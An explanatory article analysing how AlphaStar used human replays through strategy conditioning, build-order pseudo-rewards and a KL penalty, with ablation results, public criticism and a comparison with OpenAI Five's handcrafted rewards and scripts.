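AlphaStar's policy takes z as an extra input, alongside everything the agent has observed so far.

The network learned what z means while learning to imitate. At each step of a replay, it received what the human player could see, together with the z of the whole game, and had to predict the player's next action. For example, if a player has just finished a first production building and z lists an aircraft factory as a later item, some next actions become much more likely than others, so the network predicts better if it uses z. After training, the researchers could supply any z, and the network would tend to play the corresponding strategy.

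Vinyals and colleagues set z to zero in 10% of cases during this stage, so the same network also learned to play without instructions. Han and colleagues found that their own imitator beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 90% of games, whether they gave it a z of zero or one of 174 taken from human games. Following a given plan did not make the agent weaker, at least against that opponent.

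During reinforcement learning, even an agent that already responded to z could learn to ignore it and play the same strategy every time if it earned reward only for winning. The pseudo-rewards rewarded the agent for following the plan in z while it improved. For each game, the system drew a z at random from human data, so the main agents had to practise many strategies, including some they would otherwise have dropped.

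### Comparing two build orders

Vinyals and colleagues compared build orders by their edit distance, the smallest number of items that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one order into the other.

A build order in z has 20 items, but five are enough to show how the measure works. Suppose a human Protoss player built a Gateway, an Assimilator, a Cybernetics Core, a Stargate and an Oracle. The Gateway trains ground troops such as Zealots and Stalkers, the Assimilator collects gas, the Cybernetics Core unlocks more advanced buildings, and the Stargate produces aircraft, including the Oracle. The table compares three games in which an agent had this z.

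| What the agent built | Changes needed | Edit distance | Positions that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, Assimilator, Cybernetics Core, Stargate, Oracle | None | 0 | 0 |
| Gateway, Zealot, Assimilator, Cybernetics Core, Stargate | Remove the Zealot, add an Oracle at the end | 2 | 4 |
| Gateway, Assimilator, Cybernetics Core, Zealot, Stalker | Replace the Zealot with a Stargate and the Stalker with an Oracle | 2 | 2 |

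In the second game, the agent followed the plan but made one extra Zealot early. This pushed every later item back by one place, so a position-by-position comparison gives four differences out of five. The edit distance is only 2, which is a fairer measure of such a small change.

The third game also has an edit distance of 2, even though the agent never built the Stargate, which was the point of the opening. Plain edit distance counts every item equally, regardless of how much the strategy depends on it.

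Another Tencent team, Huang, Wu and colleagues, later saw this weakness in practice. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, they found that agents could easily exploit the edit-distance reward when a plan was hard to follow. The agents earned reward by making the common fighting units on the list and skipped the critical items.

An agent could receive its reward for the build order all at once at the end of the game or bit by bit during it. Han and colleagues compared z with the "immediate" build order, which is what the agent had built up to that moment. This suggests that their agent received the reward during the game. A simple scheme would give the agent 1 point whenever the distance falls by 1. Before the agent builds anything, the distance is 5, because all five items are missing. In the second game above, the distance after each item built is 4, 4,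 4, 3 and 2.

The agent would therefore earn 1 point for the Gateway, nothing for the Zealot, nothing for the Assimilator, and 1 point each for the last two buildings. The unwanted Zealot doesn't reduce the reward when it appears, because at that stage it can stand in for an item that is still missing. The penalty comes one step later, when the planned Assimilator earns nothing. Because of this delay, a reward for copying also has a credit assignment problem, though a much milder one than a reward based on the result of the game.

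Under this scheme, the total reward is the fall in distance over the game. This resembles potential-based shaping with the negative distance as the potential, except that the potential is not reset to zero at the end of the game. The agent therefore keeps its reward for following the human strategy closely, which gives it a reason to do so even if it wins less often. The pseudo-reward is meant to change the goal, so that the agent practises strategies it would have discarded if it were rewarded only for winning.

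### Comparing two sets of units

Order doesn't matter for the cumulative statistics, so Vinyals and colleagues used the Hamming distance, which counts the entries on which two lists of equal length disagree. Take a list of four Protoss units, with 1 for a unit that appeared in the game and 0 for one that did not. (The Void Ray is another aircraft.)

| | Zealot | Stalker | Oracle | Void Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
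| Human game (z) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent's game | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Disagreement | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Hamming distance is 2. The agent can still reduce it to 1 by building a Void Ray before the game ends, but it can't remove the Zealot from the list, which records everything that has ever appeared.

The list doesn't include quantities, so building one Void Ray satisfies it as well as building twenty. An agent can therefore match the human's list with a very different army. This makes the reward easy to exploit, but it also leaves the agent free to learn how many of each unit to build.

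In their reimplementation, Han and colleagues used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the sizes of the differences. For a list of zeros and ones, it equals the Hamming distance. The two would differ only if the list held quantities. For example, 8 Stalkers against 20 would add 12 to the Manhattan distance and 1 to the Hamming distance.

### Switching the rewards on and off

Each type of pseudo-reward was active with a probability of 25%. Otherwise it was zero, so the agent could depart from the corresponding part of z without a penalty.

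The number of pseudo-rewards active in a game depends partly on how many types there are. Han and colleagues used four types, for the build order, units, effects and upgrades, and gave each a 25% chance of being active for their main agent. If the system draws each one independently for every game, no pseudo-reward is active in 32% of games, exactly one is active in 42%, and two or more are active in 26%. All four are active in about one game in 250.

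Vinyals and colleagues do not explain the choice of 25%, but its effects are fairly clear. A randomly drawn z can be a bad plan, for example if it involves building aircraft against an opponent well prepared for them. If every reward were always active, the agent would always have an incentive to follow the plan, even when doing so would lose the game. If the agent cannot tell which rewards are active, its average incentive to follow each part of z is a quarter as large, while the result of the game always counts.

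### A separate value function for each reward

AlphaStar had one value function for the result of the game and another for each pseudo-reward. Each learned to predict only its own reward and contributed its own term to the policy's training.

Suppose early in a game the agent has a value of 0.10 for winning, which means a 55% chance of winning, and an expected edit distance of 3 by the end of the build order. It then makes an extra fighting unit that is not in z. This raises its value for winning to 0.12 and its expected edit distance to 4, so the action gets a credit of +0.02 from the first value function and −1 from the second.

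What the agent learns from this depends on how heavily training weights each edit against the +0.02. With a weight of 0.01, the total is 0.02 − 0.01 = +0.01, and the extra unit becomes more likely. With a weight of 0.05, the total is −0.03, and it becomes less likely. In games where the build-order reward is switched off, only the +0.02 counts.

With separate value functions, one predicts only the result of the game, whichever pseudo-rewards are switched on. A single function for the sum of all rewards would have been harder to learn, because the sum changes whenever a pseudo-reward is switched on or off.

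The weights in this example are invented. Vinyals and colleagues describe the total training loss as a weighted sum of five kinds of terms: the policy and value losses for the game's result, the same losses for the pseudo-rewards, UPGO, the penalty for departing from human play, and a standard term that keeps the policy from becoming too certain too soon. The paper does not print the weights and refers readers to supplementary files for the pseudocode and settings. The weights matter for judging the system because they determine how many wins an agent would give up to match a build order.

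### Which agents received the rewards

The October league trained 12 agents at a time, in three roles. Main agents played against all the agents in the league, including themselves, and were the ones DeepMind later entered in games against people. Main exploiters played only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses. League exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole.

| Agent type | Number | Reward for the result | Pseudo-rewards for z | Penalty for departing from human play | Return to the supervised policy |
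|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | Yes | Yes, each active 25% of the time | Yes | Never |
| Main exploiters | 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Each time a copy joined the league |
| League exploiters | 6 | Yes | No | Yes | With 25% probability each time a copy joined |

The column on pseudo-rewards relies on three sources. Vinyals and colleagues write that they trained the main agents with pseudo-rewards, but elsewhere they say the agent types differed only in their opponents and in when the system saved and reset them. Han and colleagues state that only AlphaStar's main agents used z, and they trained their own standard exploiters on wins and losses alone. Huang and colleagues also say that neither kind of exploiter used z.

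The division makes sense because a main agent had to cope with every strategy, so it needed practice in many. An exploiter only had to find one way to win, and having to follow a randomly chosen human strategy would have made that harder.

Even the main agents played some of their training games without z, free to choose their own strategy. Huang and colleagues write that the main agent was given either zero or a z drawn at random from a set taken from human data. AlphaStar also had no z when it played people on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service. It therefore chose its own strategies there, though it had learned them partly by following human plans.

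Vinyals and colleagues also used z to create test opponents. They trained agents on 17 strategies by fixing z to a hand-picked plan, such as a rush with armed towers or early aircraft, to test how well the main agents coped with strategies from outside the league.

### The supervised starting point

All the agents in the October league began as copies of a supervised policy, a network trained only to imitate people. DeepMind (2019) stressed in its October announcement that it started the league without agents from earlier experiments.

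Imitation works one action at a time. *AlphaStar Unplugged*, a later study of learning StarCraft II from replays, uses the same procedure and gives the formula for its loss. In *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), the loss for a game is

L = −Σ log μ(aₜ | sₜ),

where μ is the network's probability for the action aₜ that the human took in situation sₜ. If the network gave that action a probability of 0.6, it adds 0.51 to the loss, and if it gave it only 0.1, it adds 2.30. Training lowers the total, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. An action in StarCraft II has several parts, such as what to do, with which units and where, and each part has its own loss.

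Vinyals and colleagues then trained the network further on 16,000 winning games by very strong players. The resulting agents could build every unit in the game and varied their play from one game to the next. This largely avoids the problem of the half-learned aircraft, because an agent that starts with some idea of how people build and use aircraft doesn't have to find the whole sequence by chance. It can improve a plan that already partly works.

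But an agent that starts with human strategies can later lose them. If aircraft lose slightly more games than ground units at first, reinforcement learning can remove them from the agent's play within days, leaving it no better off than an agent that never learned to use them. Exploiters could recover such knowledge when the system reset them to the supervised policy, but main agents were never reset. Han and colleagues estimated that resets happened about once a day for main exploiters and every two days for league exploiters.

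### The penalty for departing from human play

To keep the imitation from fading, Vinyals and colleagues added a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Taking the supervised policy first, as they do in naming the two, it is

KL = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a)),

where p(a) is the supervised policy's probability for an action, q(a) is the current agent's, and the sum runs over all possible actions. If the two policies agree, the penalty is zero.

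Suppose that in some situation the supervised policy makes a worker with probability 0.6, a ground unit with 0.3 and an aircraft factory with 0.1. After losing games with aircraft, the current agent has moved to 0.65, 0.34 and 0.01. The KL divergence is then

0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.65) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.34) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.01) = −0.048 − 0.038 + 0.230 ≈ 0.14.

If the probability of the factory falls further, to 0.001, the divergence rises to about 0.37. Each further tenfold cut adds about 0.23, so the penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The agent therefore tends to keep trying a choice that people make one time in ten, and continues to gather experience with it.

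*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) lists AlphaStar among several earlier systems that add a KL penalty during reinforcement learning to keep an agent close to a policy learned from demonstrations.

The KL penalty and the pseudo-rewards both push an agent towards human play, but only the pseudo-rewards require credit assignment. The KL penalty compares probabilities at a single decision, so training can lower it directly by adjusting those probabilities, regardless of what happens next. A pseudo-reward depends on what the agent has built, so training has to use the value function to estimate which earlier decisions led to a good or bad match to the human build.

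The penalty and the pseudo-rewards also cover different parts of the game. The penalty applies to every action, including troop movements and retreats, which do not appear in z. But most of those actions have little to do with strategy. A player commits to aircraft in only a handful of the roughly 1,600 decisions in a game, so an agent could abandon aircraft, still resemble a human player at almost every step, and incur a large penalty on only a few. If its z contains an aircraft plan, however, the agent loses reward for the build order and for each missing aircraft type when the relevant pseudo-rewards are active.

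The separation isn't complete, because the supervised policy also takes z as an input. If the system gives both policies the same z when it compares them, the supervised policy favours the next item on the plan, and the penalty pushes the agent toward that item too. The pseudo-reward then matters most when the agent has strayed from the plan. The supervised policy was trained only on human games that matched their z exactly, since z was taken from those games, so it has no human example of how to return to a plan after leaving it.

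## What human-derived rewards did to AlphaStar's play

Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar's use of human games by training a series of agents, each using the human data in one more way than the last. The experiment leaves little doubt that human data mattered a great deal to AlphaStar's play, but it is much weaker evidence about the pseudo-rewards for following z.

### The human-data ablation

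The experiment used a simplified version of the league. The agents played only Protoss against Protoss on one map, Kairos Junction, and there were no exploiters to look for their weaknesses. They played about half of their games against themselves and half against their past versions. Training stopped after 10 billion steps, which would take a little over two days at the full system's speed of about 50,000 steps per second. The real league ran for 44 days.

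Vinyals and colleagues estimated each agent's Elo rating from 11,000 games against a fixed set of 57 opponents. On this scale, a program that never acts is rated 0, the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent 418, and its "Elite" opponent 603.

| Use of human data | Elo | Change | Expected score against the agent in the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 149 | – | – |
| Imitation alone, without reinforcement learning | 936 | +787 | 99% |
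| Reinforcement learning from the supervised start | 1,020 | +84 | 62% |
| KL penalty added | 1,400 | +380 | 90% |
| z added | 1,540 | +140 | 69% |

The expected scores follow the usual Elo formula. Vinyals and colleagues print a variant with e in place of 10, which would lower the last figure from 69% to 59%, but the usual formula fits their other results better. By the usual formula, the imitating agent should win 87% of its games against the Elite opponent, which is rated 333 points lower. The supervised Protoss agent won 87% before extra training on strong players' victories, and 96% afterwards.

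Without human data, the agent would win fewer than one game in five against the Very Easy opponent. DeepMind wrote in its October announcement that a system without prior knowledge had "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies in StarCraft II. A two-day run can't establish that, since an agent that starts from nothing may need much longer, but it does show that human data greatly reduced the amount of training needed.

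The third row is more surprising, because two days of reinforcement learning added only 84 points to an agent that began as a competent imitator. A possible explanation, given in DeepMind's announcement, is that an agent trained with plain reinforcement learning concentrates on the strategies that are easiest to improve and drops the rest. Such an agent could become much better at beating itself but gain little against opponents who play differently.

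The KL penalty, which discourages an agent from abandoning human choices, added 380 points, more than 60% of the total gain over imitation. The agent made this gain without any reward for following a particular human plan.

### What the last 140 points measure

The 140 points are the combined effect of several changes that came with adding z. The agent received a human plan as an extra input and earned pseudo-rewards for carrying it out. Because the plan varied from game to game, the agent also practised a wider range of openings.

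Vinyals and colleagues did not publish a run in which an agent received z but no reward for following it, which would have isolated the effect of the pseudo-rewards. If that agent had reached 1,500, the rewards would account for only 40 of the 140 points, but they would account for all 140 if it had learned to ignore z and stayed at 1,400.

The figure also depends on the order in which the researchers added the components:

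| | Without z | With z |
|---|---|---|
| Without the KL penalty | 1,020 | Not reported |
| With the KL penalty | 1,400 | 1,540 |

Both z and the KL penalty help preserve human strategies, so their effects may partly overlap. If so, z would have added more than 140 points to an agent without the penalty, and the penalty would have added less than 380 to an agent that already had z. Alternatively, an agent without the penalty might lose the skills it needs to carry out those strategies, in which case z would add little on its own.

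The choice of opponents probably favoured z. Of the 57 test opponents, 17 were agents trained to follow hand-picked human strategies. The other 40 were early agents from the full league, which had all started as imitators. An agent that trains against copies of itself with randomly drawn plans meets many human openings, so it should do well in such a test. That exposure helps if the aim is to beat people, but the rating may not hold against opponents who play in unfamiliar ways.

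In the same setup, adding main exploiters raised the main agents from 1,540 to 1,693 points, and adding league exploiters raised them to 1,824. Together, the exploiters added about twice as much as the 140 points from z. Since exploiters also expose the main agents to varied strategies, z may have mattered less in the full league than in this small experiment.

In the other result, doubling the limit on how fast the agent could act lowered its rating by 129 points, even though acting faster should have made it stronger. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agent may have learned to control units precisely instead of learning diverse strategies. If so, the variety that z was meant to protect is easily lost, and a change unrelated to human data can lower the rating about as much as removing z. The drop could also be due to ratings varying a good deal between training runs. The 11,000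 games make the rating of one trained agent precise, but they don't measure how much a second run with the same settings would differ.

### How varied the agents were

The ratings measure strength, but DeepMind also wanted variety. Vinyals and colleagues recorded which units the supervised and final Protoss agents built as each played many games against itself. They report that the supervised agent could build every unit, but don't say the same of the final agent.

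They also tracked the average number of each unit that the league's Protoss agents built during the 44 days. The mix changed throughout training, which they take as a sign of "diverse strategic progression". However, only the exploiters, not the main agents, moved rapidly from one combination to another. According to the two Tencent teams, the exploiters had no pseudo-rewards for z, so their rapid changes probably came from their search for weaknesses and from the resets to the supervised policy.

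Even so, z may have kept the main agents varied, because an average over many games can hide variety. An agent that makes only Stalkers in half of its games and only Void Rays in the other half can have the same average as one that mixes the two in every game. Finding out how many strategies an agent plays requires comparing individual games.

The league's main agents mostly became better all-round players, while its exploiters were specialists with strengths and weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues searched the whole league for groups of three agents in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each in at least 70% of games. They found about 3 million groups that included an exploiter, and only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. Newer main agents also consistently beat older ones.

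The clearest evidence that z could control an agent's strategy comes from the 17 test opponents with a fixed z, which Vinyals and colleagues call validation agents. These agents trained separately, without exploiters. Over the 44 days, the main agents learned to beat a growing share of them, where beating one meant winning more than 80 of 160 games. (One published caption describes the measure the wrong way round, but the chart's axis and the text agree that the main agents improved.)

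That is good evidence that the main agents could handle known human strategies, but the test had limits. Winning a bare majority of games is a low standard, and each validation agent repeated the same plan. The plans also had to fit the format of z, which covers what a player builds. z can't specify an unusual way of using ordinary units, such as a series of small raids on different parts of a base, so the test would include one only by chance.

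### Ratings against people

On Battle.net, AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, with no z to follow. Its ratings are on Blizzard's scale, called MMR.

| Race | Supervised agent | Final agent | Final agent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 25 of 30 |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 18 of 30 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 18 of 30 |

The supervised agents, trained purely by imitation, were on average better than 84% of ranked players. In *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, Irpan says he had expected imitation to fail in a game this long, because a small mistake takes an imitator into a situation that people rarely reach, where it has fewer examples to copy and makes a larger mistake. He guesses that the replays came from enough players of different abilities to include many such situations and ways to recover from them.

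The final agents ranked above 99.8% of players. Their ratings were about 2,350 points higher on average than those of the supervised agents, but this difference reflects all the training after imitation, including the league, the KL penalty and z. DeepMind did not put an agent trained without pseudo-rewards on Battle.net, so the ratings can't show how those rewards affected play against people.

Because the agent played these games without z, people who watched them saw the strategies it chose most often but could not tell how many others it could still play. An agent might be able to carry out fifty plans when z specifies them and still choose the same two or three without it.

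### The first version against professionals

Critics of AlphaStar often confuse two versions of it. The version that beat TLO and MaNa in December 2018 was not restricted to a camera view, so it could observe all the visible parts of the map at once. It also had looser speed limits than the other version.

Both professionals noticed varied play, and MaNa, according to DeepMind, saw different strategies in almost every game. But DeepMind chose a new agent for each game, and *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) notes that each agent had an incentive to use its own set of units. The variety MaNa saw was between agents and may have come partly from the rewards that created this incentive, so it is poor evidence that any single agent could change its plan.

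The same arrangement made it hard for people to adapt because, as The Escapist pointed out, the professionals never faced the same agent twice. Irpan wanted one agent to play a long series against one professional, to test whether the professional could learn to exploit the agent and whether it would adjust.

MaNa's only win came in an exhibition game in January 2019, against a new agent with a limited camera. MaNa used drops, in which a flying transport unloads troops inside the enemy base. According to Irpan, the agent responded by wasting time moving its army back and forth across the map. Korzekwa considers three possible causes, none of which is a fault in the rewards: the camera, only seven days of training, and flaws that all the agents shared. He suspects that the first two mattered most, since agents with as little training had lost 94% of their games against the agents that beat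 MaNa.

The most common complaint about the first version was its speed. Korzekwa examined five-second bursts and found that AlphaStar reached nearly 500 actions per minute or more in combat in each of its wins over MaNa. Professionals in the games he studied usually peaked at 200 to 350 in combat, and he found no clear case above 450. He concluded that speed had substantially influenced the match. An agent this fast can win with an ordinary plan, so these games are a poor test of strategy.

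### Criticism of the October version

For its Battle.net games, DeepMind limited the agent to 22 actions in any five seconds and gave it a camera view. TLO, who co-wrote the paper and had advised on the limits, said the agent no longer felt superhuman. People then complained about its judgement rather than its speed.

In *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* (2019), the forum user orthonormal wrote that the agent had a few solid builds for each race and carried them out superbly, but reacted little to its opponents. In one game as Terran, it trapped its own units behind its factories. Terran factories can fly, so it could have lifted one out of the way, but it destroyed one and started to rebuild it before the units had left. Korzekwa reports similar blunders, and a failure to change tactics when a plan was not working, in games that players believed were against AlphaStar.

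orthonormal thought the weakness was worst for Zerg, a race that depends on scouting the opponent and choosing a response. In this account, the Zerg agents settled on early attacks that a prepared player could easily stop. The Terran and Protoss agents therefore never practised against a good Zerg player in a long game, and they were weaker against human Zerg players as a result.

The published results give this last claim little support. The final Protoss agent won 10 of 12 games against human Zerg players and had a slightly higher rating against them than against Protoss players. The Terran agent did have its lowest rating against Zerg, but the difference was small and based on 15 games. These figures cover only the final agents, and an earlier version, halfway through training, played many of the games people discussed that summer.

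Outside researchers raised related doubts. Dave Churchill of Memorial University of Newfoundland, quoted in Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, considered AlphaStar vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before. Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University told Gizmodo that it was "likely exploitable" because its game theory was less sophisticated than that of the leading poker programs he had helped to build. He suggested letting people knowingly practise against it for tens of thousands of games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that anonymous games don't measure how well the agent would withstand repeated attempts to exploit it.

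*Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions* (Irpan, 2019) describes a rough consensus that the agent had clear gaps in its knowledge of the game but won through very fast and accurate control. A newer version still won four of five show games that November against Serral, the 2018 world champion.

### Were the human-derived rewards to blame?

Most of these criticisms are about other parts of the system. Sandholm's is about the game theory behind the league. orthonormal's post also blames the league, as well as a lack of causal reasoning, which it defines as working out how an opponent would respond to a move. Blocking in one's own units has no obvious connection with z, which doesn't record where a player puts buildings.

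Another objection is that AlphaStar relied on people at all. The Conversation contrasted it with chess and Go programs that had learned by playing only against themselves. This objection applies mainly to imitation, which gave the agent its starting point, though the KL penalty and the pseudo-rewards meant that human play continued to influence the agent through the rest of training.

Professional players disagreed about whether AlphaStar's play was familiar, as it should have been if human data had confined the agent to known strategies. MaNa said after the first matches that the agent had "a very human style", while TLO wrote in a Twitter post, reproduced by Fortune (2019), that it played completely differently from a human. The professional Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer said that the October version's strategies and style were entirely its own. DeepMind published two of these three opinions,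 and Kelazhur had advised the project, so they are not independent reviews. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with an agent that only repeated human games.

The form of the KL penalty may explain how the agent could keep human strategies and still add new ones. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 20% to an action that people never take, and reduces the probabilities of all the human choices in proportion. The divergence is then −ln(0.8), or about 0.22. This penalty is limited, so the agent will still learn the action if it wins enough games. But the divergence grows without limit as the probability of any human choice approaches zero. The penalty therefore discourages dropping old options more strongly than adding new ones, although a strategy made of many unusual steps is penalized at each step.

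The pseudo-rewards could have discouraged adaptation more directly. The z from a human game may list Void Rays but not the scouting that made them a good choice. An agent that scouts, finds strong anti-air defences and changes its plan loses some of the pseudo-reward.

Leaving each pseudo-reward off most of the time reduced this risk, and AlphaStar's designers had a reason to accept some of it. Vinyals and colleagues wrote that they used human data partly to make the agent robust "against likely human play". An agent that faces thousands of human opponents benefits more from learning the usual openings than from inventing its own. The ablation is consistent with this argument but can't confirm it, because the test opponents were also derived from human play.

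The pseudo-rewards may have made AlphaStar worse at adapting, but this remains an open question. To answer it, DeepMind would have had to train a second league without them, show both sets of agents the same enemy buildings and count how often each set changed its plans.

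## How much human knowledge each system carried

OpenAI Five got its extra rewards from a table that people wrote, while AlphaStar's main agents got theirs from records of human games. Both teams had published their papers by the end of 2019, and each paper compares the two systems, but neither comparison covers everything that people contributed.

### How the teams described each other

In October 2019, Vinyals and colleagues wrote that OpenAI Five had learned from "handcrafted rewards" and used hard-coded sub-systems for parts of the game. They also wrote that OpenAI had simplified some rules, allowed only some of the heroes and let its agents see without a camera view. These last three points concern the difficulty of the task more than human knowledge, and the limit on heroes may have mattered little. OpenAI Five could play 17 of the 117 heroes, but in small training runs with 80 heroes,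 Berner and colleagues found that early learning was only about 20% slower.

Berner and colleagues published their own comparison in December, acknowledging that OpenAI Five bought its items by script. They wrote that AlphaStar had handled similar decisions, such as its build order, by conditioning on statistics from human replays during training. They did not mention AlphaStar's imitation of human players or its penalty for departing from human play. DeepMind's comparison omits that OpenAI Five learned without imitating anyone.

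The teams also described their systems differently. OpenAI said in 2018 that its agents used "no human data". DeepMind's David Choi wrote in 2020 that AlphaStar had "minimal handcrafting". Both descriptions can be roughly true, because human knowledge can enter a system through handcrafted reward weights, as in OpenAI Five, or through replay data, as in AlphaStar.

| Where knowledge entered | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar |
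|---|---|---|
| Reward weights | 21 weights, a health curve, time weighting and team spirit | Result of the game, rewards for matching z, and the balance between them |
| Scripted behaviour | Buying and storing items, upgrading abilities, running the courier | None reported, apart from a limit on actions |
| Human games | Item purchases, used to vary training games | 971,000 replays for imitation and for z, then 16,000 top-level wins for fine-tuning |
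| Starting policy | Random | Imitation of human players |
| KL penalty | None | Towards the imitating policy, on every action |
| Choice of observations | About 16,000 values, some estimated by script | Up to 512 units, a map and player totals |
| Training randomisation | Heroes, items, abilities, starting strength, lanes, Roshan's health | Random choice of z from human games |

### Decisions that OpenAI Five never learned to make

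Dota 2 players decide what to buy throughout a game, and the right items depend on the hero and the opponents. OpenAI Five left these decisions to a script, which bought each hero's main items in a fixed order. For the first part of the game, the script also kept every hero supplied with consumables, items that are used up for a single benefit such as healing. A separate schedule determined which of a hero's four abilities to improve at each level. Hand-written rules also controlled the courier and chose which items a hero kept ready for use.

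OpenAI had originally written the item and ability builds for its scripted bot. Berner and colleagues thank Michael Cohen, known as Tortedelini, for Dota 2 guides and builds, so some of this knowledge came from outside the team. OpenAI similarly approved a few dozen item builds for the 2017 one-against-one bot and picked one for its matches.

Teams need wards, items that reveal part of the map, and human players usually leave the buying to the heroes who will end the game with the least wealth. To follow this custom, OpenAI trained an extra output of the network to predict each hero's final rank in wealth, and the script used this prediction to choose the buyer.

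Berner and colleagues believed that the agent could eventually have played better without the scripts, but they left the remaining ones in place because the agent already played at a superhuman level. Moving a decision from a script to the agent also took engineering work and could destabilize training. An agent that uses a new action badly at first may learn never to use it, much as an AlphaStar agent might stop using aircraft before learning to use them well.

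OpenAI had difficulty moving buyback decisions from a script to the network. Buyback lets a player pay gold to bring a dead hero back immediately. When OpenAI gave the network control in every game at once, it made worse decisions than the script, and the agent began adapting its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused buyback. OpenAI solved this by giving the network control in a small share of games and gradually increasing that share.

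To choose heroes before a match, however, OpenAI used the agent's own predictions of who would win instead of human advice. There are 4,900,896 ways to form two teams from 17 heroes, few enough to evaluate them all in advance. A program then picked the hero that gave the team the best chance of winning, assuming the opponent made its strongest reply.

### The claim of "no human data"

Berner and colleagues repeated the 2018 claim in a narrower form, writing that OpenAI Five trained "without any human gameplay data". A footnote gives an exception. To prepare the agent for opponents with different items, the training system randomly deleted items from each hero's standard build and inserted others, drawn from the distribution of what people usually buy for that hero. According to the footnote, this was the only part of the system that relied on data from human games.

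The claim is accurate about how the network learned to act. The network started with random parameters, and nobody trained it to predict human players' moves. Purchase frequencies contain no information about how to fight or when to attack a tower.

The claim is misleading as a description of the whole system. A guide writer's item build summarizes what people have learned over many games, even if the programmer who copies it never opens a replay. The random purchases also partly served the same purpose as z in AlphaStar, since both drew on human choices to make training games resemble games against people.

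OpenAI Five depended on people more than AlphaStar did for decisions about what to build or buy. AlphaStar practised human build orders in training but chose its own when it played on Battle.net. OpenAI Five was still buying items from a human-made list when it beat the world champions.

### What AlphaStar took from people besides replays

The replays showed when people built a Stalker or a Void Ray, so DeepMind did not need to decide what each unit was worth. Its researchers still chose which parts of a replay to put into z, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that this choice "required domain knowledge". They picked openings and unit types, which players regard as central to strategy, and then chose distance measures to suit them. Someone who knew nothing about StarCraft II might have recorded the number of clicks or the average position of the army instead.

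Choosing the fine-tuning data also meant choosing which players to copy. The full set of replays came from players rated above 3,500, while the 16,000 games used for fine-tuning were wins by players rated above 6,200. Fine-tuning on these games, together with the KL penalty that held the agent near the resulting policy, favoured the habits of very strong players.

Some of those habits were probably never intended as part of the strategy. AlphaStar's interface let it select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can, but it did not seem to exploit this. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to what it had learned from people.

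DeepMind also used human games to design AlphaStar's network, choosing and tuning its components by how well they worked in supervised learning, where the network was trained to imitate human players. The agent in the ablation that used no human data therefore still had a network design selected on human data.

The choice of observations also gave both systems human knowledge. For each hero, OpenAI Five received the number of creeps and heroes on the line between itself and that hero. This count matters for abilities that hit the first unit in their path, and a network given only positions would have to compute it. Scripts also estimated some facts that the game does not display, such as how many melee creeps were attacking a unit. AlphaStar received the armour upgrades of visible enemies and the time until their next attack, which human players have to infer or remember.

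Expert-made observations reduce how much an agent has to learn, though it can sometimes manage without them. OpenAI's early agents received no information about the areas where one hero's ability rains down shrapnel. They learned to walk out of these areas, apparently because their health was falling, but did not learn to avoid entering them. Choi objects that expert-made observations tie a method to a single game, since another problem may have no expert to make them.

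### Goals that any beginner knows

OpenAI's reward table reads like a list of what every new player learns in the first hour: gold is useful, dying is bad, and enemy towers must be destroyed. Berner and colleagues describe the rewarded events as ones that players generally agree are good. The agents also learned how to win a fight, when to leave a lane and how to take over the opponents' safe lane, none of which the table explains.

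In the win-only experiment, an agent with none of these rewards still beat the scripted bot, which supports this reading. On this view, the agent could have found the same strategies without the table, which mainly gave it earlier feedback on whether the game was going well.

The idea that a beginner could have written OpenAI Five's reward list fits the signs of most rewards better than their sizes. A beginner would probably reward kills, not subtract points for them to offset the gold and experience they already bring. OpenAI added the lane penalty in response to a problem it saw in training. A beginner's list without these refinements might have worked just as well, but OpenAI never tried one.

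### Expert judgement about exchange rates

A beginner knows that gold and barracks are both good, but not how much gold a team should give up for a barracks. OpenAI's reward table sets rates for such trades. With team spirit at zero, a barracks is worth as much to each hero as 1,000 gold, the Aegis as much as 833, and a full bar of mana as much as 125. Most difficult decisions in Dota 2 involve giving up one good thing for another, so whoever sets these rates influences nearly all of them.

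The rates matter especially because the shaped reward, unlike potential-based shaping, was not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. A poor estimate of a barracks' value could therefore lead the agent to keep making the wrong trade, however long it trained.

OpenAI's designers found that their first choice of rewards worked fairly well. This could be because the experts knew the right weights from the start or because a wide range of weights would have worked. The paper includes no run with the same events and different weights, which would be the most helpful comparison for telling these explanations apart.

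DeepMind avoided most of this work by using human replays. When a strong player delays an army to build a second base, that choice reflects a judgement about what each is worth, and an imitator can learn the judgement without anyone assigning numbers. DeepMind still had to set one important trade-off by hand, between following z and winning.

### Knowledge outside the reward

AlphaStar probably got most of its human knowledge from outside the reward. Imitation alone produced agents better than most ranked players. In DeepMind's ablation, adding the KL penalty gave a much larger gain than adding z, and the pseudo-rewards were only part of what z contributed.

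The case is less clear for OpenAI Five, though its scripts and training randomisation were both important. In March 2017, OpenAI's first agent could beat other bots but struggled against people. OpenAI then varied units' health, speed and starting level during training, and the agent began to beat people. Later, when a test player kept beating the one-against-one bot, OpenAI increased the variation and the player started to lose. OpenAI did not publish controlled comparisons for these episodes, so continued training may explain part of the improvement. Still, the episodes suggest that changing the training games could matter as much as changing the reward.

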